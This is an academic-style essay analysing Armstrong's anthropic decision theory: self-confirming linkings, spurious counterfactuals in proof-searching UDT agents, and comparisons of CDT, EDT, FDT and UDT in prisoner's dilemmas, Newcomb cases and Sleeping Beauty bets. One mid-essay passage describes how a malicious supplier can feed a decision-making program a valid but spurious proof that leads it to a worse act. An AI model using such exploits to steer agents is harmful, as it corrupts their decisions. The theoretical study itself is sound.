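The test has given sensible results so far, but we have tried it only on convenient linkings. The following analysis applies Armstrong's definition to more difficult cases, and is not his own.

The simplest self-confirming linking allows every joint decision, L = X × Y. Whatever the agents choose will be in this set, so the linking is self-confirming in every game, but it gives them no guidance. Two agents who were going to defect can believe it, defect and get 1 each. If the theory requires only that agents implement some self-confirming linking, these two satisfy it.

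Theorists of cheap talk have a similar problem. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Both sides want her to have the job that suits her. In one equilibrium, Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her. In another, Rayco ignores whatever she says and gives her the undemanding job. Sally then has no reason to make what she says depend on her ability, and if it doesn't, Rayco is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one.

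Farrell and Rabin consider the babbling equilibrium absurd in Sally's case, because people who share a language don't treat each other's words as noise. They conclude that the definition of equilibrium needs a further rule to select the plausible equilibria. The definition of a self-confirming linking also needs such a rule if it is to give agents any guidance beyond what they were already going to do.

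A linking that excludes few outcomes raises another difficulty. Suppose it rules out only the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which the first player defects and the second cooperates. The second player is then certain to get 2 if she cooperates. If she defects, the first player might do either, and she expects 1 + 2q, where q is the probability that he cooperates. The first player expects 1 if he defects and 2p if he cooperates, where p is the probability that she cooperates too.

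If p is above one half and q is below it, both players cooperate and the linking is self-confirming. If both p and q are below one half, the first player defects and the second cooperates, which the linking excluded. The linking itself doesn't specify p or q. "We will decide the same" needs no such probabilities because it pairs each act of one agent with exactly one act of the other.

### Linkings that name one outcome

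At the other extreme, a linking may allow only one joint decision. An example is {(C, D)}, which means that the first player will cooperate and the second will defect. If the first player believes this and treats defecting as unavailable, she can only cooperate, and she gets 0. The second player defects and gets 3. Both decisions match the linking, so it is self-confirming.

By the same reasoning, every single outcome of every game passes. (The players do need some way of telling which of them is first, such as a number on the door. If two copies each believed "I will cooperate and you will defect", both would cooperate, and both would be wrong.)

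It seems odd to say that the first player chose to get 0 when she could have had more by defecting. She rejected that act only because she believed that she wouldn't do it. To judge whether she has a better reason, we need a value for the act that the linking excludes, and the definition doesn't provide one. There are several ways to assign it:

| Linking | Treat excluded acts as unavailable | Hold the other player's act fixed | Assume the worst the other player could do |
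|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Both defect | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| First cooperates, second defects | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| First defects, second cooperates | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A causal decision theorist holds the other player's act fixed. A player who expects the other to cooperate can get 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating, so "both cooperate" fails. Under this rule, a single outcome passes only if neither player could gain by changing her own act alone. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory.

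A more pessimistic player might assume that if she departed from the linking, the other player would do whatever was worst for her. Defecting is then worth 1, less than the 2 she gets if both cooperate, so "both cooperate" is self-confirming. A player whom the linking assigns a payoff of 0 would still defect, since defecting guarantees her at least 1. Whether a linking is self-confirming can therefore depend entirely on what a player assumes the other would do if she departed from it, which the definition doesn't specify.

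We might avoid choosing a rule by accepting only linkings that leave all of each agent's acts possible. "We will decide the same" satisfies this condition, because it excludes combinations of acts without excluding any individual act. No single-outcome linking satisfies it in a game where the players have a real choice. But the condition also excludes some useful linkings. Two people approaching each other in a corridor would benefit from believing "we will both keep left", and the belief would not be suspicious. The condition also doesn't help with the trivial linking, which satisfies it because it excludes nothing.

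Farrell and Rabin's example shows why it would be a mistake simply to prefer the most informative belief that passes. Sally now knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for a particular task or, at a higher salary, as a manager who will choose the task herself. Sally gets 3 as a manager, 2 if hired for the right task and 1 if hired for the wrong one. If she kept quiet, Rayco would make her a manager, because it prefers that to guessing.

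Nonetheless, in one equilibrium she reveals the right task and gets only 2. This equilibrium holds because Rayco interprets any sound she makes, even "I refuse to tell you", as naming one of the tasks, so silence is not an option for her. Farrell and Rabin grant that this is logically consistent but find it ludicrous. The same objection applies to a single-outcome linking that passes only because the agents treat their other acts as unavailable.

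A linking can pass under every rule in the table and still be a bad one. "Both defect" passes them all, but it gives each player 1, when "we will decide the same" would have given each 2. In the stag hunt, "we will both hunt hare" and "we will both hunt stag" both pass, but the first is worth 7 to each player and the second is worth 9. Self-confirmation shows that a belief would be true if the agents held it, but they could still have done better with a different belief.

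### Spurious counterfactuals

The problem of excluded acts takes a more exact form in research on programs that make decisions by proving theorems, where it arises even for a program on its own. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) discusses a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent judge a policy by how well things would go if its own algorithm always followed it. In the version that Vladimir Slepnev made precise in 2011, the program looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take this act, my payoff will be 10". Once it has a proof for each act, it takes the act with the highest proven payoff.

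Suppose a program can take either 5 or 10. It should take the 10, but its reasoning may lead it to take the 5. This can happen because, in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. If the program could prove that it won't take the 10, it could also prove "if I take the 10, my payoff will be 0". Benson-Tilsen calls such a statement a spurious counterfactual.

If there is a proof that the program takes the 5, there is also a proof that it doesn't take the 10, and so a proof of the spurious statement that taking the 10 pays 0. If the program finds that proof before the genuine one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. So if it is provable that the program takes the 5, it does take the 5.

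This conclusion is conditional, but Löb's theorem removes the condition. The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic, the formal theory of whole numbers in which the program searches for proofs. If the theory can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Here S is "the program takes the 5", so the theory proves S and the program takes the 5. The argument works only if the theory can prove enough about the program's search order to show that the program would find the spurious proof first.

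We can think of "I will take the 5" as a single-outcome linking for one agent. This belief excludes an act, the excluded act gets an arbitrary value, and the choice based on that value makes the belief true. Every statement the program proves along the way is true, including the claim about getting 0, so checking its beliefs for errors would not help.

Someone else could exploit this weakness. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that a certain act is best, the agent performs that act. Otherwise, it works out the problem itself. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid but spurious proof, and by acting on it the agent helps make its conclusion true.

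Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called playing chicken with the universe. The program first checks whether it can prove that it won't take a given act. If it finds a proof, it immediately takes that act. This would make the proven statement false, and a sound theory proves no falsehoods, so no such proof can exist. The program therefore can't rule out any of its own acts in advance, and the spurious counterfactuals disappear. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the simple class of agents he models, this strategy, or an equivalent way of ordering the search, is the only one that guarantees the best available payoff.

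Agents could treat linkings similarly, by performing any act that a linking ruled out for them. All four single-outcome linkings in the prisoner's dilemma would then fail. For instance, two agents who believed "both defect" would both cooperate. The linking "we will decide the same" would be unaffected, since it doesn't rule out either act.

Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the repair, because the program seems to undermine its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether a program that could edit its own code would keep the clause. And the method doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. Such an agent has to evaluate acts to which it gives probability 0, and the usual formula for conditional probability then divides by zero. Wolfgang Spohn's theory of dependency equilibria has to deal with the same difficulty.

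Another approach is to look for a general way to separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that, roughly, the genuine consequence of an act should have a shorter proof than the spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two acts. The first pays 5, and the second pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the second only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that doing so would pay 10.

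If the agent took the riskier option, Peano arithmetic would have proved that the payoff was 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, and if arithmetic is inconsistent, the payoff is 0. This gives a short, valid proof of "if the agent takes the riskier option, it gets 0". That seems wrong, because arithmetic is presumably consistent and the payoff would have been 10. The agent never finds the proof it needs to take the riskier option, so it gets only 5.

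## The linking implicit in causal decision theory, and its rivals

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) expects the other agent to decide in a certain way, and this expectation can rule out some joint decisions. Armstrong therefore counts it as a linking, roughly "the other agent will maximise as if we decided independently", and says it is self-confirming. The agent may not think she believes in any linking, because she treats the other agent's decision as independent of hers.

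We can check this in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two copies both believe CDT's linking. The first expects the second to notice that defecting yields one unit more whatever the first does, and so to defect. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she defects too. The second reasons the same way about the first, so both defect, as each expected the other to.

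In this game, CDT's linking allows only one joint decision, (D, D). It passes the test even though the agents could cooperate, because neither would gain by cooperating alone. But they get only 1 each. If they had believed "we will decide the same", which is also self-confirming, they would have got 2 each.

Armstrong generalises this in a footnote to the 2017 revision, saying that in many situations some self-confirming linkings are strictly better for all the agents than CDT's. He thinks this is clear and gives no argument for it. It is not true of every game. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so no linking could be better for both.

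The 2011 paper instead said that identical causal decision theorists will generally not be linked, while identical evidential decision theorists will be. This seems to conflict with that paper's own test for a link, which is a proof of agreement that still holds when the agents act on it. Two causal copies in the prisoner's dilemma seem to pass, because each can prove that both will defect, and knowing this gives neither a reason to change. Armstrong presumably meant that causal decision theorists make no use of the proof. His theory requires agents to choose as if they controlled both decisions, which causal decision theorists never do. The 2017 terms are clearer, because they let us say that causal copies have a linking, but a worse one than they could have had.

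### Games with several equilibria

CDT's linking describes how the other agent will reason. This is enough to work out what she will do in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in many other games.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing her own strategy alone. A strategy can be mixed, meaning it assigns probabilities to several acts. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but some other games have more. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, discusses two standard games with three each.

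One of them is Bach or Stravinsky. Ann and Bob want to go to the same concert but can't confer, and Ann prefers Bach while Bob prefers Stravinsky. If they choose the same concert, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get nothing. Both choosing Bach and both choosing Stravinsky are equilibria. In the third equilibrium, each chooses his or her own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each expects 2/3, which is less than the 1 each would get if they met at the other's favourite concert.

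Suppose that Ann and Bob both believe CDT's linking, but Ann expects Bob to choose Stravinsky and Bob expects Ann to choose Bach. Ann will go to Stravinsky and Bob to Bach, and they will miss each other. Each maximises given their expectations, so the linking is true. It excludes none of the four outcomes in this game, so it helps them no more than the trivial linking that allows everything. A stronger belief, "we will reach a Nash equilibrium", would exclude the outcomes in which they miss each other. But they could both believe this and still miss each other, if Ann had the Bach equilibrium in mind and Bob had the Stravinsky one.

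Identical copies have the same expectations, which removes some of these failures but not all. In the stag hunt, two copies of a causal agent who expect each other to hunt hare will both hunt hare and get 7 each, though they would have got 9 each by both hunting stag. *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, a forum discussion, uses this game to show that a causal agent can fail to coordinate even with exact copies of itself.

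The other game with three equilibria is hawk and dove. Two doves get 6 each and two hawks get nothing. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 7 and the dove gets 2. Two of the equilibria have one hawk and one dove. Deterministic copies can't reach these because they always do the same thing. In the third, each plays dove with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3, or about 4.67. Copies who believed "we will decide the same" would both play dove and get 6 each.

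| Game | Payoff to each copy under CDT's linking | Payoff to each copy under "we will decide the same" |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt, without randomising | 7 or 9, depending on what they expect | 9 |
| Hawk and dove, mixed equilibrium | 14/3 on average | 6 |

### The causal case for defecting

Causal theorists know that copies who cooperate get more, but they still think each copy should defect. Their main argument is dominance. Defecting gives a copy one unit more whatever the other copy does, so it is the better act however likely the other is to cooperate.

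Everyone accepts that a dominance argument fails when the agent's act affects the facts that the argument holds fixed. For example, a student might reason that he will either pass the exam or fail it, and that in both cases he would have a better week if he didn't revise, but revising affects whether he passes. A causal theorist uses dominance only when the act has no causal influence on the facts in question. One copy's act has no such influence on the other's, so she thinks that dominance applies to the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. An evidential theorist also requires that the act not be evidence about those facts. The dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because each copy's act is evidence about the other's.

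In 1979 David Lewis connected the two halves of this dispute by arguing that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. With the payoffs we have been using, the two problems match exactly. A player gets 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does, and 2 if the other player cooperates, whatever she does herself. The 1 corresponds to the $1,000 in the transparent box, which she can take. The 2 corresponds to the $1,000,000, which is in the opaque box only if the predictor foresaw that she would leave the $1,000 behind.

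Nobody makes a prediction in the prisoner's dilemma, but Lewis thought that a Newcomb problem needs only some process that could serve as one, and that a replica's reasoning would serve very well. Spohn likewise calls the dilemma a two-sided Newcomb problem, because each player's choice stands in for a prediction of the other's.

Lewis thought it rational to take both boxes, so he concluded that the prisoners should defect. But someone convinced that a rational agent takes only the opaque box can use the same comparison to conclude that copies should cooperate.

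Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument of Davis and Hofstadter a fallacy. He accepts that two rational players in the same situation will choose alike. But to find out which act is rational, a player has to compare what she would get from each, including when the other player acts differently. The symmetry argument rules out outcomes where the players act differently before she has made this comparison, on the grounds that rational players won't reach them. Binmore thinks we have to work out what is rational first, and only then can we say what two rational players will do. If it is rational to defect, both will defect, and they will still have chosen alike.

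Spohn finds the same gap, although he thinks cooperation can be rational. He discusses the argument as the mirror principle, which says that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Mutual defection satisfies this principle just as well as mutual cooperation does. The argument therefore needs a theory of rationality on which players in this situation cooperate, and he says that without one it more or less assumes its conclusion. He tries to supply such a theory with a causal defence of cooperation. He also finds it hard to see how the principle would apply to a game that isn't symmetric.

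Spohn's point also applies to linkings. The pair (D, D) belongs to the set {(C, C), (D, D)}, so a causal copy can believe both "we will decide the same" and CDT's linking, and defect without contradicting either. In Armstrong's theory, copies who believe "we will decide the same" cooperate only because each also maximises her expected utility given that linking, and so compares only (C, C) with (D, D). Binmore objects to this comparison. The self-confirmation test can't answer this objection, because it assumes the comparison when it works out what each agent would choose.

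### The argument from better results

Another reply to the causal theorist is that her rule predictably leaves her worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies who follow CDT get 1 each, whereas they would get 2 each if they both cooperated. If the purpose of a decision rule is to help agents get what they want, this looks like a serious objection.

Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, make this argument in general terms. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* reports that they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. They therefore think that an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its copy should stay silent. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, they think that an agent who can see the $1,000,000 should still leave the $1,000. They also think that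 a blackmail victim should expose the blackmailer, even if he would lose less by paying, because people who behave like this are seldom blackmailed.

The causal theorist answers that the two groups had different opportunities. A player whose copy cooperates can get 2 or 3, and takes the smaller amount if she cooperates. A player whose copy defects can get 0 or 1, and takes the larger amount if she defects. The cooperator ends up with more only because she was in a better position. Lewis gave the same answer about Newcomb's problem, where people who take both boxes almost never have a full opaque box in front of them.

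This is a coherent answer, though it is less convincing about copies than about Newcomb's predictor. One can think of the predictor as an eccentric who rewards irrational people, but in the prisoner's dilemma a causal agent is in a poor position only because her opponent reasons as she does. She can agree that it would be better to be a different kind of agent, but she will say that this is a separate question from what she should do now, given that she can't change what her copy does.

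A comment on *Can you control the past*, an essay about a perfect copy of a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself, explains why changing her own decision rule would help a causal agent less than one might expect. With her new rule, she would take one box only if the predictor had examined her after the change. If it had made its prediction earlier, she would still take both, even if it could have foreseen the change. By the same reasoning, she would want to cooperate with copies made after the change. She would have no causal reason to cooperate with a copy that already existed, since changing her own rule wouldn't change the copy's.

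*ECL potential objections and FAQ* discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which CDT does worse even though there is no predictor or copy. Bob has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and you must choose one of two bets on P. P is the claim that the past has caused you to choose the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false.

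A causal theorist takes the first bet, because she can't affect the past and the first bet pays more whether P is true or false. But by taking it she makes it certain that the past did not cause her to take the second, so P is false and she loses $1. If she had taken the second bet, P would have been true and she would have won $1. Ahmed argues that any theory worth calling causal must recommend the first bet.

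The causal theorist can again answer that the past left her with a choice between losing $1 and losing $10. That answer is less comfortable here, because she can work out before choosing that she will lose. The commenter who brought up the case was not persuaded either, and thought that such arguments rely on vagueness about causation. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and Ahmed's cases support evidential decision theory (EDT), so neither theory is right about all of them.

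Cooper and colleagues instead consider keeping CDT and changing what the agent believes about her location. Newcomb's predictor might work by simulating the agent. If she can't tell whether she is the simulation, taking only the opaque box might cause the predictor to fill it. Suppose she assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation and wants the original to have as much money as possible. Leaving the $1,000 then has an expected benefit of $500,000, from the chance that she is the simulation, and an expected cost of $500. Cooper and colleagues ask whether similar beliefs could lead a CDT agent to follow the policy that would be best to adopt in advance in Newcomb-like problems generally.

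The calculation requires the simulation to care about the original's money, but selfish copies don't care about each other's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference if a selfish copy is unsure which player she is, because she gets one unit more by defecting in either position.

The argument from results shows that copies who believe "we will decide the same" do better than copies who believe CDT's linking. Each belief would come true if both copies held it, so neither is a mistake about the facts. But a causal theorist can object that one copy doesn't cause the other to adopt the better belief by adopting it herself, so the original dispute about which act to choose recurs over which belief to adopt.

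### Evidence, computation and policy

The theories that favour cooperation between copies give different reasons for it. Under EDT, a copy cooperates because her choice is evidence that the other will do the same. Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), identical copies cooperate if they believe "we will decide the same".

Armstrong illustrated the contrast between EDT and CDT with two identical copies voting on a policy that needs a unanimous vote to pass. The copies will vote the same way. He associated CDT with the view that each is responsible for half of the result, and EDT with the view that each is fully responsible, because the policy would have failed if she had voted against it. The example doesn't separate the theories very well. If the other copy votes in favour, a single vote against still defeats the policy, so a causal theorist could also claim full responsibility. But ADT clearly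 fits the full-responsibility view, since it tells an agent to choose as if she controlled all the linked decisions.

EDT and ADT differ over evidence that has nothing to do with other agents. For example, a gene might make people more likely to smoke and also give them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On a simple reading of EDT, someone who enjoys smoking should give it up, because smoking is evidence that she has the gene. Many defenders of EDT reject this reading. Under ADT, an agent links her decision only with those of agents who would accept the same linking. A gene is not an agent, so the smoker has no reason to quit.

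They can also differ about probability. ADT always uses the probabilities of an outsider, but EDT doesn't settle how an agent should take account of her own existence, and combining it with the self-indication assumption (SIA) has an odd effect. A non-indexical Beauty who gives tails a probability of 2/3, and also counts both purchases, values the coupon at

⅓(−x) + ⅔ · 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − (5/3)x.

She will pay up to 80p, although on Sunday she would have wanted to stop at 67p. Tails gets extra weight twice, in her probabilities and in the number of purchases. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that clashes like this one are no reason to reject SIA. A rule for updating beliefs needs its own evidential justification, and the post maintains that SIA has one. Someone who agrees can accept Beauty's 80p or attribute the clash to something other than SIA, whereas Armstrong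 avoids the clash by leaving SIA out of the calculation.

FDT relies on a shared computation instead of evidence. Its forerunner was timeless decision theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) added the outputs of abstract computations, including an agent's decision, to the causal diagrams that causal theorists use. Two pocket calculators of the same model will give the same answer to the same sum because both carry out the same calculation, though neither affects the other. Similarly, an agent following FDT asks what would happen if the computation she is carrying out had a certain output. If the output were "cooperate", both copies would cooperate.

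This gives the expected answer about the gene, which doesn't carry out the smoker's computation. But it requires an account of what would have been true if a fixed mathematical function had produced a different output, and this is where programs that search for proofs ran into spurious counterfactuals. ADT only requires the agents to compare the joint decisions that their linking allows, without saying which facts of mathematics would have been different. As a result, it doesn't specify how they should value acts that the linking excludes.

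Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses a whole policy, as if she had not yet learned which situation she was in. One policy covers both copies, so neither has to infer anything about the other. An answer in *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* calls this a global way of deciding, whereas CDT and EDT are local because the agent decides from her own position, using all the information she has there. In the stag hunt, an updateless agent compares the two policies, finds that hunting stag is worth 9 to each copy, and chooses it. She can't get stuck in the outcome where each copy hunts hare because it expects the other to.

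The same answer gives a case where the global view is much easier to take. Someone offers you a large pile of money only if you are the sort of person who would take most of it but not all. If you choose a policy in advance, you will obviously want to be that sort of person. Once you are looking at the pile, it is harder to explain why you shouldn't take everything. You would have to think that taking it all might mean the money wasn't really there, perhaps because you were in a simulation.

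| Theory | Why a copy's choice varies with one's own | What two copies do in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | It doesn't, because neither choice causes the other | Defect |
| EDT | One's own choice is evidence about the copy's | Cooperate |
| FDT | Both choices are outputs of one computation | Cooperate |
| UDT | One policy, chosen as if in advance, covers both | Cooperate |
| ADT | Both agents accept a self-confirming linking | Cooperate if the linking is "we will decide the same", defect if it is CDT's |

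### How closely anthropic decision theory matches its relatives

In the 2017 revision, Armstrong says that ADT is "nothing but the anthropic version" of UDT and FDT, which he considers far more general. The description fits Sleeping Beauty well. Another answer in *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* treats Beauty as an agent following FDT. She assigns heads and tails probability 1/2 each and doesn't ask which waking she is in, because she identifies herself with the algorithm that runs in all of them. For each act, she works out how good the world would be if the algorithm chose it. If she is non-indexical, she will pay up to 67p for the coupon, as she does under ADT and for much the same reason.

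Unlike its relatives, ADT also gives an account of how copies value each other. One participant in the discussion objected that perfect coordination with all your copies wouldn't tell you how much their well-being should matter to you. Armstrong's distinctions between selfish, average utilitarian, total utilitarian and non-indexical agents address that question at least in part, by showing what follows from each attitude. Another participant suspected that Armstrong had found a neat method of calculation and was reading too much into it. But this objection mainly concerns whether he has explained anthropic probability, and the prices don't depend on that.

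ADT matches FDT and UDT less closely in how it chooses a linking. Two identical copies who follow FDT can't both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because each considers what would happen if their common computation had the output "cooperate" and finds the result better. Two copies who follow ADT could both defect, because ADT's definition, taken literally, allows any self-confirming linking, including CDT's. Armstrong obviously doesn't intend this, and a further rule would prevent it, such as a rule that agents should never settle for a linking when another is better for all of them. FDT and UDT don't need this rule for identical copies, because their agents already make that comparison when they choose.

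ADT and updateless decision theory also treat commitments differently. In a case from Derek Parfit, a starving hitchhiker promises to reward a driver for taking him to town. Both are selfish and rational, and both know that the hitchhiker will have no reason to pay once he arrives, so the driver leaves him behind. An updateless agent would pay, because the policy of paying gets him to town. Armstrong wanted agents following ADT to succeed here too, so in 2011 he defined "decisions" to include precommitments. An ADT hitchhiker then pays because he bound himself beforehand, whereas an updateless hitchhiker would pay even if he had never thought about it before reaching town.

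The 2011 paper shows how much can depend on whether decisions are linked. It adapts a story of Bostrom's in which Adam and Eve are the first two people and have a 50% chance of conceiving. If they do, they will have a trillion trillion descendants. One coupon pays Adam and Eve £1 each if they have no descendants, and another pays them £1 each if they do. Everyone is selfish. If Adam and Eve decide as themselves, their decisions are not linked with those of their descendants, and they value the coupons equally.

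Suppose that everyone begins life as a fully rational baby who doesn't yet know who they are. The babies have the same information and the same selfish aims, so their decisions are linked. If there are no descendants, a baby is certain to be Adam or Eve, so a policy of taking the first coupon is worth 50p. If there are descendants, the chance of being Adam or Eve is 2 in 2 + 10²⁴, so a policy of taking the second coupon is worth £1/(2 + 10²⁴). The first policy is worth about 5 × 10²³ times as much as the second.

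Babies who can bind themselves will commit to trading at close to that ratio and keep to it even after they find out that they are Adam and Eve, while babies who can't will go back to valuing the coupons equally. Armstrong also describes agents who were never ignorant babies but who keep the commitments they would have made if they had been. An updateless agent who cared selfishly about whoever she turned out to be would behave like them. ADT allows for all of these agents and doesn't determine which of them Adam and Eve ought to be.

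## What causal reasoning achieves when copies share a goal

Two selfish copies who follow causal decision theory (CDT) get 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by defecting at the other's expense. Non-indexical copies serve the same cause, so neither has any reason to exploit the other, and they may not need a linking. If each copy chooses the act whose effects best serve the cause, they might do as well as linked copies, without either believing that her choice settles the other's.

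With the coupon this works, provided the copies have the right probabilities.

### Four prices for one coupon

The coupon costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A non-indexical Beauty can combine either causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) with either anthropic assumption. Under CDT she counts only the purchase she is about to make, while under EDT she also counts the one that will accompany it if the coin landed tails.

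| Combination | Probability of tails | Purchases counted on tails | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | 1/2 | 1 | ½ − x | £1/2 |
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1 | ⅔ − x | £2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 | 2 | 1 − (3/2)x | £2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 − (5/3)x | £4/5 |

On Sunday, Beauty would value a policy of buying at 1 − (3/2)x. Linked copies value it the same way, and EDT with SSA gives the same formula. CDT with SIA gives two thirds of that amount, so the two values always have the same sign.

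Suppose a world has an outside probability P, Beauty wakes N times in it, and each purchase there gains her cause X. On Sunday, that world contributes P × N × X to the value of the policy of buying. If Beauty uses SIA and CDT, she multiplies the world's weight by N and counts X once. If she uses SSA and EDT, she leaves the weight at P and counts X for all N wakings. Both combinations include N once, as the Sunday calculation does. CDT with SSA omits N, and EDT with SIA includes it twice.

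Both mistakes cost money on average. At 60p, a Beauty who follows CDT with SSA refuses to buy, although on Sunday she would have expected a policy of buying to gain 10p for her cause. At 75p, a Beauty who follows EDT with SIA buys, although on Sunday she would have expected this to lose 12.5p. If tails led to ten wakings instead of two, the highest price worth paying would be about 91p, but the CDT Beauty would still stop at 50p and the EDT Beauty would go up to 99p.

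The Beauty who follows CDT with SIA gets the price right without any belief about what the other copy will do. Her purchase adds the same amount to the cause whether or not the other copy buys, because the payoffs from separate purchases add up.

### Divided and total responsibility

Armstrong also describes this overlap in terms of responsibility. Each copy, like each of his two voters, can take full responsibility or divide it with the other. SIA with divided responsibility leads to the same decisions as SSA with total responsibility, because SIA multiplies a world's weight by the number of copies and dividing responsibility cancels this out.

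Divided responsibility is not quite the same as CDT, however, and Armstrong says only that EDT with SSA "generally" reaches the same decisions as CDT with SIA. A unanimous vote with invented figures shows where they differ. On tails, there are two copies, and their cause gains £3 if both vote yes. On heads, there is one copy, and the cause loses £4 if she votes yes. On Sunday, the expected value of voting yes is ½ × £3 − ½ × £4, a loss of 50p, so the copies should vote no, the same decision that EDT with SSA gives.

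A copy who follows CDT with SIA and expects any other copy to vote yes regards her own vote as decisive on both heads and tails. She values a yes at ⅔ × £3 − ⅓ × £4, a gain of about 67p, so she votes for the losing policy. If she expects any other copy to vote no, her yes achieves nothing on tails and costs £4 on heads, so she votes no. Under CDT with SIA, she therefore votes the way she expects any other copy to vote.

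Armstrong concludes from the cases where the two combinations agree that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. There are two main arguments for having probabilities. One is that an agent whose bets are inconsistent can lose money whatever happens. The other is Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from some conditions on reasonable degrees of belief. Under both arguments, the agent can choose her starting probabilities freely, and Armstrong thinks neither argument gives a way to choose between SSA and SIA. He also points out that one can formulate anthropic decision theory (ADT) with several assignments of probability, so he considers none of them fundamental.

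We could deduce Beauty's credence from the price she pays for the coupon if we also watched her in Newcomb's problem, but not from the price alone. If she took only the opaque box because she follows EDT, then a maximum price of 67p would show that her credence in heads was 1/2, and a maximum of 80p would show that it was 1/3.

### What the betting arguments show

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, instead concludes from the same overlap that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. The argument uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. She must be willing to accept the bets even when she knows exactly how the bookmaker will offer them.

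This last condition rules out a Dutch book that Joseph Halpern had proposed against thirders. His Dutch book needs a bookmaker who makes his second offer only on Monday. If Beauty knows this, she learns from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads rises to 1/2 and she refuses.

Christopher Hitchcock avoided the problem by having the bookmaker sleep, wake and lose his memory just as Beauty does. The bookmaker then knows no more than she does and has to offer the same bet at every waking. Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for causal halfers, and Briggs devised another set that does the same for evidential thirders. The amounts below omit the few pennies the bookmaker adds to make each bet attractive.

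| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each waking | +$10 | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |
| Briggs's Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Briggs's bet at each waking | −$20 | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A causal halfer considers Hitchcock's waking bet fair, since ½ × $10 − ½ × $10 is zero, and she takes it for the extra pennies. An evidential halfer refuses because she counts a loss of $20 on tails. A causal thirder also refuses, because she gives tails twice the weight of heads. In Briggs's version, an evidential thirder values the waking bet at −⅓ × $20 + ⅔ × $10, which is also zero, so she accepts it.

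Briggs also proves a converse result, that no Dutch book works against causal thirders or evidential halfers. Both accept exactly those bets for which the sum of P × N × X over all worlds is positive. The proof compares a Beauty of either kind with an imaginary agent who bets only once in each world, for stakes multiplied by the expected number of wakings. Paul Teller showed in 1973 that nobody can make a Dutch book against the imaginary agent if she updates her beliefs in the standard way. Any Dutch book against Beauty would yield one against the imaginary agent, so no Dutch book against Beauty is possible.

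A second argument, about accuracy, gives the same pairing. Suppose we penalise Beauty at each waking by the square of the distance between her credence and the truth. If her credence in heads is c, the expected total penalty is ½(1 − c)² + ½ × 2c², which is smallest when c is 1/3. If we average the penalties within each world, the factor of 2 disappears and the best credence is 1/2. Briggs argues that a causal theorist should minimise the total, because inaccuracy at one waking doesn't cause inaccuracy at another, and that an evidential theorist should minimise the average.

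Armstrong objects that the betting argument depends on an assumption about how much the copies value each other. The $5 loss on tails is the total across Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. That total matters to a Beauty who serves one cause throughout, but if each awakening is selfish, no single agent suffers the whole loss. He also thinks the argument needs diachronic consistency, so that the agents who accept the different bets act as one person.

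The proof of immunity has limits even for copies who share a goal. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a variant of the problem in which evidential theorists lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires Beauty's act to be evidence about what she does in situations where her information is different but symmetrical, whereas Briggs considers only wakings that Beauty can't tell apart.

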